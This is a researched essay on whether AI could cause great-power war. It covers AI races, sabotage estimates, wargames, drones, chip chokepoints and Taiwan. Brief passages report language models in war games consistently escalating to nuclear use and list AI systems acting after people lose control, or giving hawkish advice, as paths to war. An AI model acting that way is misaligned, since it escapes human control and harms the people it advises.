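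American politicians talk about an AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. But politicians can talk this way with exports and jobs in mind, without expecting a decisive strategic advantage.

Many AI researchers take sudden change more seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which more than half saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Leaders who came to share that view would hold one of the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous.

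Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and the writer of *Import AI*, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Most people would think it crazy not to tell leaders about powerful AI, but leaders who understand how powerful it could become may be more willing to attack a rival over it. Not telling them is probably worse, because they would eventually see for themselves what AI could do, and those who found out late would have less time to negotiate.

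### Whether a faster race is safer

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how fast AI development should go. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long "pre-AGI zone" in which states are deeply unsure of their rivals' capabilities and intentions and may miscalculate. She accepts that states have ways to manage this danger, but thinks a faster and more open race could make them safer by giving them a shared understanding of the risks sooner. She also thinks AGI itself could then help governments predict events and misunderstand each other less.

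Brundage regards speed as the danger. He argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as their systems become more capable. He forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers, and will make it much easier to carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. He also warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

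In Fearon's terms, Kreps is mostly worried about private information, while Brundage's warning about striking first describes a commitment problem. A faster race could reduce the information problem but worsen the commitment problem. Suppose the ambiguous period carries a 2% risk of war each year. The total risk is about 18% over ten years and about 6% over three, so the shorter period is safer unless racing raises the yearly risk above about 6.5%. Powell's argument about sudden shifts in power is a reason to think it might.

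Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but countries that fear falling behind have good reason to hide their progress. The collection's editors think the disagreement probably depends on whether the race would be open and whether Brundage is right about how competition affects safety. Even an open race might bring clarity only briefly, because the arrival of AGI would create new uncertainty if superintelligence might soon follow.

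Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course progress takes. Their strategy does not aim to speed up or slow down the race.

### Putting numbers on sabotage

Delaney estimates the chance of sabotage in the course of examining an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone, and they think the threat of sabotage will hold everyone back. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and, for simplicity, makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur:

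- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that the whole argument holds. The result is sensitive to small changes. It would be 15% if each figure were ten percentage points lower, and 39% if each were ten points higher.

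Delaney's figures also imply a 42% chance that China carries out damaging sabotage, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. The 17% is not an estimate of the chance of war, because the sabotage might be a cyberattack and the United States might respond by moving its AI work underground. Both figures are also conditional on the United States heading for superintelligence alone, and Delaney notes that the United States might decide not to race, at least visibly, if it expected sabotage to succeed. Even so, he is much more pessimistic than Burdette and Demelash, unless nearly all of the sabotage would stop short of war.

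He does expect milder attacks to be much more likely than severe ones. The mildest on his list are cyberattacks on data centres and the training of AI models. Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring American criminals to cut cables, is next, followed by the assassination of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes. The most severe are nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the United States.

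China's motive would be distrust, because the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that it thought threatened its core interests. But Delaney notes that using even a decisive strategic advantage would have drawbacks. Confronting China could divert resources from very fast growth at home and end profitable trade, so the United States might prefer to leave China alone. This applies the abundance argument to the leading state, but it would reassure Chinese leaders only if they believed it.

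China might also hold back because it feared retaliation or expected to copy American advances before the gap became decisive. But even with the same models, it might have too little computing power to compete.

Others doubt that governments would take the threat of sabotage seriously. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could judge a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

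Delaney agrees there is no clear red line but thinks a threat can work without one. NATO countries have not specified exactly when they would shoot down a Russian drone, yet the possibility still makes Russia more careful. China could also begin with small attacks to show it was serious, which would leave time for talks before a full war. He also thinks AI computing is centralised enough to sabotage fairly easily.

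The number of targets is a strong objection to any plan to destroy a country's AI industry, but delaying it by six months might require much less damage. The lack of a clear threshold for attacking is a harder problem. The United States could expand its data centres and training runs gradually, leaving China no obvious point at which to strike. China might then wait too long, or attack after a step that the Americans considered routine.

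Retaliation would be difficult too. Mueller points out that many attacks, including cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, could remain covert, and a government can't easily punish an attacker it can't identify. This makes sabotage more tempting than missile strikes. It also means a government might blame its rival for an accident or a third country's attack.

### Restraint now and later

Rendall and colleagues also expect restraint for now. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless activity. But at least one American analyst has argued that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres if China seemed about to reach AGI first.

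Rendall and colleagues think restraint would be less likely if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. In 1962 the United States ran some risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But American aircraft could photograph the missiles, and the Soviet Union could end the crisis by withdrawing them. A government worried about a rival's AI might have weaker evidence, and the rival could not so easily give up what it had learned.

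So it matters whether outsiders could see an intelligence explosion. Delaney expects one to last long enough for China to notice it, with help from its spies and from weak security at American AI companies. If important discoveries stay hidden, as Pruet and colleagues fear, the leader might get through the most dangerous period before anyone attacked. But rivals might also attack because they wrongly believed the leader had made progress.

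War could also start over something other than AI. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Delaney thinks attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were fighting over the island. Such a war may be a more likely route to strikes on data centres than one that either side starts because of AI, so someone who thinks preventive war is improbable could still expect these strikes.

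### Six ways AI could lead to war

Burdette and Mueller considered a wider range of dangers with two RAND colleagues, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. RAND summarises the six as follows:

- Military or economic gains from AI could persuade leaders that they had new opportunities for aggression.
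- Leaders could attack to stop a rival from making such gains.
- AI could make war cheaper in lives and equipment, so leaders would have less reason to avoid it.
- Economic and social upheaval at home could tempt leaders to direct public anger at another country.
- AI systems could take military action by accident or after people lost control of them, and so start or worsen a crisis.
- AI advisers could give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

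The concentration argument mostly concerns the first two. The third and fourth could weaken the case for peace through abundance. Machines that did much of the fighting would make war cheaper, and growth that put millions out of work might make a government less secure.

The four researchers conclude that these scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. These are good reasons, but they come mostly from experience with slower shifts in power. Small risks can also add up. If each of the six scenarios had an independent 2% chance of causing a war, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 11%. Even if AI is unlikely to cause a war directly, it might make an existing dispute more dangerous.

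The agreement among these assessments is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people worked on them. Burdette co-wrote both the study of preventive attack and the Bulletin article. Mueller co-wrote the article and contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which Mitre helped to edit.

### Exercises and games

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a wargame scenario called Two Moonshots, part of RAND's Day After AGI series of exercises. Someone playing the national security adviser led the participants as they discussed options presented by their staffs and recommended a course of action to the American president.

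The players first learned from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked the government for direct support. The company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI.

The participants had to decide whether to believe either claim, much as governments would in Kreps's ambiguous period. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. None of RAND's published main takeaways concerns a military strike.

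Their advice depended on what they thought being first would mean. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. These views also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

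This fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that beliefs about a lasting lead matter, but it can't show that those beliefs caused the participants' advice. Participants who already favoured a hard line on China may have been quicker to see a first-mover advantage. RAND could test for causation by telling randomly chosen groups that the advantage would last either three months or 20 years, then comparing their recommendations.

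In another game, Intelligence Rising, players whose governments believe they are falling behind have gone further, sometimes using military force to stop the leader in the AI race from deploying transformative AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the game, which typically has four teams, each playing a key actor in that race, such as the government of China or the United States. The game's developers say they have grown more concerned about this use of force over time. Disrupting the chip supply tends to slow AI in the game without stopping it, and makes the situation less stable.

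Intelligence Rising shows that people who take on these roles can talk themselves into an attack, but not how often real governments would. Its developers designed it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and players start in conditions that resemble a race. Participants in Two Moonshots likewise had no say over whether China began its programme.

Six runs are also too few to rule much out. Even if nobody had recommended a strike, up to 39% of similar groups could still choose one, by the usual 95% standard. Players know that nobody will die if they choose badly, which may make them bolder than a president would be, or calmer, since they don't have to fear for their own country.

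The largest gap in the evidence is what Chinese leaders think. *Two Moonshots* tested advice to an American president, and the experts who have estimated how China would react to an American lead mostly work for American or European institutions. Delaney's 70% is an outsider's guess about what a small group in Beijing will believe several years from now, and confidence that China would stay calm rests on the same kind of guess.

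Some researchers have language models play the leaders instead. In games run by Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, the models consistently escalated, often as far as using nuclear weapons, according to VICE's *Could AI Trigger a Nuclear War?*. This may be because the military writing they were trained on has more about crises that escalated than about crises that leaders defused. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more sceptical that AI will start a nuclear war any time soon. Games played by language models help in judging the danger of bad advice from AI, the last of RAND's six paths, but reveal little about whether human leaders would attack a rival to stop it from building AGI.

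## Studies of leaders who need fewer soldiers and workers

A government that decides to attack still needs soldiers to fight, workers to make the weapons, and taxpayers or lenders to pay for them. In late October 1918, German admirals ordered the fleet out for a last battle against the British. The crews refused, whereas obedient robots would presumably have sailed. The revolt spread to the cities, and within two weeks the Kaiser had abdicated and Germany had signed an armistice.

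Many people fear that AI will remove this restraint by doing the work of soldiers and workers who can refuse. This fear about concentrated power within a government applies even if the country is rich. Pruet and colleagues heard versions of it from national security experts, who warned that AI could make it politically easier to go to war. Some worried that authoritarian governments would use AI to manipulate information on a large scale and drive their people to war.

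But this restraint has often been weak at the start of a war. In August 1914, most of Europe's large socialist parties voted to fund the war, although they had promised to oppose a war between the great powers.

### What a war costs the leader

In the bargaining example from the first section, A had a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100, each side lost 10 by fighting, and the bargaining range was 50–70. Suppose A's leader gets the whole prize but bears only a tenth of the country's losses. War is then worth 60 − 1 = 59 to the leader, and the range shrinks to 59–70. A deal is still possible, but a smaller misjudgment could now prevent it.

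If fighting also brings the leader a political benefit worth 15, such as popularity or an excuse to jail opponents, war is worth 74 to the leader. B won't give up more than 70, so no deal is possible. Growth would do little to change this. If it raised the country's loss from 10 to 25, the leader's own loss would rise only from 1 to 2.5.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It identifies three ways autonomous weapons could make war more likely: by improving the odds of success, lowering the economic cost of war, and increasing the political benefits of fighting. In Fearon's model, better odds only shift the range of acceptable deals, so they would probably cause war only if they came suddenly or the other side failed to recognise them. Lower economic costs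 and greater political benefits narrow that range or eliminate it.

According to the dissertation, none of the three is guaranteed, and each would only slightly increase the incentive for America's competitors to attack a third country. It recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning and to reduce the burden of mobilising rather than of fighting, because this would make its commitments more credible. Robots might therefore help protect a place like Taiwan if they made it easier for an ally to come to its aid.

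A threat is usually hard to believe when a state sacrifices nothing by making it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager argue that some such threats become credible when the state has autonomous weapons that reduce what it would lose in a conflict and its target has none. The target might then give way without a fight, which would keep the peace on the stronger state's terms.

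### Public support when machines fight

Leaders who depend on public support can use force more freely if voters mind it less. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) tested this by showing Americans descriptions of imagined attacks that differed in a few details. Respondents generally supported drone strikes most, strikes by crewed aircraft less, and attacks by ground troops least. Republicans supported force more than Democrats did, but both groups preferred drones to troops. Respondents did not expect drones to be more successful, so the lower risk to Americans probably explains the preference.

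Using drones changed support about as much as other known influences, such as the likelihood of civilian casualties. Walsh and Schulzke thought this effect was probably too small to greatly change how often the United States goes to war. When a nonviolent option was available, respondents consistently wanted to try it first, whatever the weapon.

Even this modest effect may not be real. People who read that a government has chosen drones may infer, for example, that the conflict would be unusually dangerous for troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the design in three experiments but led respondents to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for using force then no longer differed between the two. Walsh worked on both studies, which makes the failed replication more persuasive.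 Shelby, in *Prone to Drone*, found that people supported force more when it involved drones because they saw drones as less risky than ground forces. This finding may have the same weakness.

Precise weapons can also make the public more critical. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, respondents who expected an accurate attack were more disappointed by civilian deaths than those who expected an inaccurate one, even though the outcome was the same. In a third experiment, about planned drone strikes in Yemen, the attackers' ability to spare civilians affected support more than whether the insurgents threatened the United States. But concern for civilians fell when an attack put even a few Americans at slight risk. Walsh and Schulzke suggest this concern might also fade if an enemy could strike American forces or territory, as China could.

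Weapons that choose their own targets are less popular. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes to these weapons depend heavily on whether people think they make more mistakes than weapons under human control, so better AI could weaken the opposition. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 study of several countries, earlier experiments relied almost entirely on Americans and often described terrorist targets, which may have inflated support.

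Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, describes a newer experiment on representative samples of Americans and Israelis. It varies whether a person or a machine decides to strike, and whether the target is presented in words or pictures. The article reports no results.

Evidence from authoritarian countries is scarcer. The RAND dissertation found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a hypothetical military intervention, and that moral arguments could influence them most. However, Russians may not answer questions about war frankly.

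### More incidents, less escalation

Machines are easier to risk than people, but losing a machine also causes less anger. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested whether having a crew aboard explains such differences. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after an imaginary country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a similar plane with a crew of four, all of whom died.

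All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were the three that had lost a crew. The drone teams still worried about looking weak, and they proposed measures such as diplomatic protests and shows of force. One concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a survey of 158 American military officers, respondents also favoured a stronger response to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone, even when the pilot survived.

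In 2016 CNAS asked 259 members of the American public three related questions. About half of them read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The table shows the percentages who approved of each action, as reported in CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*.

| Action in a territorial dispute | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send one's own aircraft into the disputed area | 52% | 42% |
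| Shoot down the other country's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the next enemy one | 23% | 64% |

The first row may contain an error. CNAS describes that gap as statistically significant and larger than the second one, but a 10-point gap in a sample this small would not normally be significant.

Suppose the last two rows were the chances that a government would shoot down an intruding aircraft and that the intruder's government would then retaliate. A drone flight would lead to retaliation 0.72 × 0.23 = 17% of the time, and a crewed flight 0.45 × 0.64 = 29% of the time. Each drone flight would be less likely to lead to retaliation, but drones would cause more retaliation in total if states sent them more than about 1.7 times as often as crewed planes. That is plausible, because the Predator in Lin-Greenberg's game cost about $4 million and the crewed plane about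 $17 million.

CNAS also surveyed 656 people, most with an interest in military affairs, and 263 members of the Indian public. The first group answered much as the American public did. Indians were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but the type of aircraft made no significant difference to their other two answers. They were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. CNAS suggests that India's long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir may have made Indians used to such clashes. Drones might therefore do less to limit escalation between hostile neighbours.

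States seem to use force in more situations once they have drones. According to figures that Walsh and Schulzke cite, the United States carried out four drone strikes in Pakistan in 2007 and 119 in 2010, though it was not officially at war there. But the number fell to 48 in 2012, after criticism of civilian deaths and tighter rules, so politics still restrained the government. This is weak evidence about war between states because the targets were militants who could do little to hit back.

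About 100 countries now have access to military drones, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that drones have made leaders willing to deploy military force in more situations, but that these confrontations have not necessarily escalated. Leaders might avoid sending drones where the stakes are high, which would make drones look safer than they are. Lin-Greenberg replies to this objection in *Wargame of Drones* that China uses them over contested waters and that the United States has sent them to the Baltic states.

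His findings mostly concern how a state responds when it loses a machine, not when a machine kills its people. If they also apply to an attack on a data centre, which has few staff, such an attack might be more tempting. But one player called the Predator mostly disposable, and no government would regard its most important AI site that way.

### Rulers who need nobody's consent

Public attitudes matter only if leaders have to respect them. If AI let a small group run the armed forces and the economy alone, studies of dictatorships would be a better guide than studies of public opinion. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that civilian regimes whose senior officials could hold the leader to account were about as unlikely as democracies to start disputes with other states. Personal dictatorships and military juntas started them more often.

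Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies had won more than nine in ten of the wars they started since 1816, while dictatorships had won about six in ten of theirs. Reiter and Stam argued that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully, though other scholars dispute how the two classified some of the wars.

Weeks's results suggest that powerful colleagues can restrain a leader even without elections. These colleagues have influence partly because the leader needs the officers, officials and police who answer to them. A leader who could replace these people with AI would become more like a personal dictator, even if the constitution stayed the same. Past dictators had to worry that their soldiers would desert or overthrow them, so a ruler with a fully automated army might be less restrained than any in Weeks's data.

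But personal dictators have often fought their way to power, and their ambition may explain some of their aggression. An official who gained the same control through AI might be more cautious. A secure ruler would also have less need of a victory to stay in office. In Powell's model, the ruling faction that would fight a war destroying up to about 31% of the stakes had only an even chance of keeping power without a victory. If AI gave it a 95% chance without a victory, and victory made staying in power certain, it would fight only if the war destroyed less than about 3%.

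Oil states are the nearest precedent for governments that are rich without needing many workers or taxpayers. In *Petro-Aggression* (2013), Jeff Colgan argued that oil income frees leaders from pressure at home but gives them a reason to avoid wars that would interrupt exports. He found that oil states with revolutionary governments, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, were especially likely to start conflicts, while other oil states were not. If AI income works the same way, its effect on war will depend heavily on who controls it.

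Some wars could even become less likely if leaders depended less on the public, because the public sometimes wants war. Vladimir Putin's approval rating in Levada Center polls rose from about 65% to more than 80% after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. A ruler who did not need public approval would gain less from a popular war.

Abundance might make the public more cautious about war. People generally pay more to avoid a risk of death as they get richer, so a wealthy population might oppose any war that could reach its own cities, even if robots did all the fighting. This opposition would restrain an elected government, but it would matter much less to a ruler who needed neither the people's votes nor their work. Such a ruler would still have to fear being killed in nuclear retaliation.

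## What the AI economy of 2025 and 2026 shows

Most of the evidence so far comes from older technologies and earlier wars. By December 2026 there were also two years of records on AI itself, covering who owned the chips, how the United States and China restricted each other's supplies, how much growth AI had brought, and a war in which drones hit data centres. Nobody had yet built the systems that the two claims are about, so these records mostly show whether the conditions for each claim were starting to appear.

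### Who holds the chips

AI runs on specialised chips, and researchers compare countries by the total computing power of the chips they hold. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that, since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and the remaining 18% to all other countries. The Chinese figure includes Chinese-made chips.

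Ownership is just as lopsided. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that their share had been falling. The 5% figure excludes chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power, which would raise the Chinese share to 7% or 8%, with a range of about 6% to 11%.

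The companies that use AI chips do not always own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes to the cloud companies that supply it. American companies also build data centres abroad, where another government has authority over the site.

The American government does not fully control these companies either. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, even as American forces were using its Claude model in operations against Iran. A rival would probably conclude from this that the government can use the best American AI in a war, even if its makers object.

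World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a country with a seventh of America's computing power is about 20 months behind. China's best models are perhaps only two or three months behind America's, because ideas spread more easily than chips. The chip figures therefore fit the concentration claim better than the model figures do. The gap in chips might matter more if AI systems came to do most of the research and progress depended on how many a country could run.

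The United States can't make most of these chips itself. The Taiwanese company TSMC produced 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), while the share of all chips made in American factories fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021. TSMC needs machines that use ultraviolet light to print extremely fine patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and KubeDojo's *The Chip War* notes that no country controls the whole supply chain.

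China's position is weaker still. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says that China has some of the best AI engineers but can't make leading chips in the numbers or quality it wants, mainly because its chip-making equipment is poor. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

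Measured by computing power, then, China looks like the declining state in Powell's model, and it has not attacked anyone over that decline. But two years without an attack are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the risk were 10% a year, there would be an 81% chance of no attack in two years.

### How a chokepoint becomes leverage

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that one country controls and others can't quickly replace. Ordinary trade discourages conflict because both sides lose when it stops. When trade stops at a chokepoint, the dependent country loses far more than the country in control, which can therefore use the threat of a cutoff against it.

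Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, it would lose 5 a year and China would lose 30. The United States could threaten to stop while risking only 5, and China would make any concession worth less than 30 to keep the chips. Now suppose China also sells minerals to the United States. China would lose 3 by stopping, and the United States would lose 25. If both stopped selling, the United States would lose 30 and China 33, so each has good reason not to cut off the other's supply.

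This balance gives both governments a reason to become self-sufficient. If new mines and refineries cut the American loss from 25 to 5, then in a complete stop the United States would lose 10 and China would still lose 33. American negotiators could then demand more, and might demand too much, as in Mayer and colleagues' model of the two economies.

Standard trade statistics hardly show this kind of dependence. Rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, are a tiny share of world trade by value, but factories stop without them. China mined 61% of the key rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted by S&P Global (2026).

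The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In April 2025 China used its own chokepoint, limiting exports of some rare earths in retaliation for President Trump's tariffs, and that October it announced much broader controls. Within a month both sides had retreated. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says that China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences for several minerals. The United States would cut its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspend for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

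This is probably the clearest case in these two years where interdependence restrained both governments. But it was also successful coercion, since the United States gave up a security measure after China threatened its supplies. People who expect trade to keep the peace can cite it, and so can people who expect states to exploit every advantage.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit up to a million chips. Judging by Epoch's figures, China had the equivalent of about two million chips of similar speed, including smuggled ones, so the sales could have increased its computing power by half.

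Few orders came. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was trying to build its own range of chips instead and was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He had an interest in portraying China as weak. But if he is right about the motive, China turned down a large short-term gain to avoid depending on a rival. Copeland's trade expectations theory would predict this of a state that doubts the trade will last. This is a problem for the abundance claim, because a government that won't take the gains from trade has less to lose by fighting.

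The minerals truce also only partly worked. In May 2026 China was still tightly restricting yttrium and scandium, which manufacturers use in aerospace, weapons and chipmaking, according to BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). After a summit in Beijing that month, the White House said China would address the shortages.

The United States tightened its own controls again on 16 November, three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule targets Chinese companies that use advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. That week, Trump said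 he might let China buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

Bessent says the United States wants to "de-risk" its trade with China rather than end it, but de-risking will be slow. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that China could use its control of raw materials, magnets and batteries to hold up American plans for robots and self-driving vehicles, and argues that only a coalition of countries can match China's scale. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) says the United States may soon also need Chinese basic chips for a wide variety of electronics, because China is building so many factories to make them.

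So far AI has increased world trade. Exports of AI-related goods, such as chips and computing equipment, doubled from $1.9 trillion in 2014 to $3.8 trillion in 2025, while trade in goods as a whole grew by 40%. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* takes these figures from the insurer Allianz Trade and adds that China supplied 18% of the exports and Taiwan 12%. The growth in trade is evidence against the worry that AI will quickly make countries self-sufficient. But export controls steer the most valuable part of this trade towards friendly countries, and in Martin and colleagues' study, trade with third countries raised the risk of conflict between neighbours.

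### Taiwan's chip plants

Many people in Taiwan and abroad call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield". The idea is that China won't risk destroying plants it needs, and that the United States will defend them for the same reason. In a report published by Insurance Journal (2026), Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output. That would be a larger shock than the pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09.

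RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and people from industries that use chips discussed what to do if a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan cut off chip supplies. They generally found no good short-term options. RAND concludes that the countries best able to withstand the disruption have the advantage. For now, the United States appears better able to withstand it than China, since Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages.

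The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* raises the opposite possibility, that Chinese leaders might expect a war to hurt the American economy more than their own and so be more willing to start one. This conflicts with Epoch's estimate less than it seems to, because Epoch traces all kinds of chips through the whole economy, including the ordinary ones in cars and household appliances. Export controls cover the most advanced chips, which China can hardly buy from Taiwan anyway. China could therefore lose more than the United States overall, but less of what it needs for the best AI.

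The shield also weakens as each country builds its own plants. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* points out that if China stopped needing Taiwan's factories well before the United States did, the United States would be vulnerable. It notes that one TSMC plant in Arizona is operating but is far from replacing those in Taiwan. If the United States stopped needing Taiwan's factories first, China would have less reason to expect the United States to fight for the island.

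TSMC's plants are worth little to an invader who can't keep them running, but a government worried about falling behind in AI might see more value in denying them to its rival. When capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old, and TSMC makes nearly all the chips that provide it. Destroying the plants would stop most of the growth.

The attack would not close the gap, however. The United States would keep the chips it already had, and at its 2026 output Huawei would need more than 30 years to make up the difference. So the attack makes sense only for a government that is more worried about falling further behind than about being behind already, as the declining state is just before an intelligence explosion.

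China claimed Taiwan long before anyone valued Taiwan's chips, and a war could still start over that claim. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, argues that there is a good chance Xi will escalate over the island before he pays serious attention to AI. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi, in Shenzhen, urged the United States to do "the right thing" on Taiwan, and that Trump said he did not support Taiwanese independence.

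Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* argues that the AI race and the military tension around Taiwan now intensify each other. China is trying to end its dependence on Taiwan's chips, while the United States is becoming more dependent on them even as it tries to bring production home. Taiwan's chip plants probably still discourage war, because both economies would suffer badly without them. But this protection could fade over the same years that AI makes the plants more important.

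### Growth and shortages

Companies were spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. That is roughly 0.9% of world output, which is about $110 trillion by Bloomberg's figures. Statisticians count this spending as output as soon as a company builds a data centre, before any AI inside does useful work, so it is better evidence of what investors expect than of what AI has delivered.

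The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025, close to its usual rate and far below the 30% a year that some economists think AI could bring. Drexler's argument has not had a real test, because no leader yet stands to lose a vastly larger income by going to war. Abundance had not arrived in these years, so it can't explain the peace between the United States and China.

AI's immediate effect has been shortages. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production the binding constraint on new computing capacity, because demand has exceeded manufacturers' forecasts and new factories take years to build. Memory chips, electricity and grid connections have also been scarce.

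When chips are scarce, trade in them is closer to Drexler's fixed total, where one side gains only what the other loses. IFP studied whether making H200s for China would leave fewer chips for American customers. CNAS argues that scarcity gives the United States more leverage and more reason to decide who gets each chip. For now, this favours the concentration claim. The shortage may end once manufacturers build enough factories, but rising demand could prolong it for years.

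Poorer countries play little part in producing AI. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks even middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union may never catch up if progress keeps requiring enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if AI speeds up its own development. It also warns that AI companies could cut off weaker states from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

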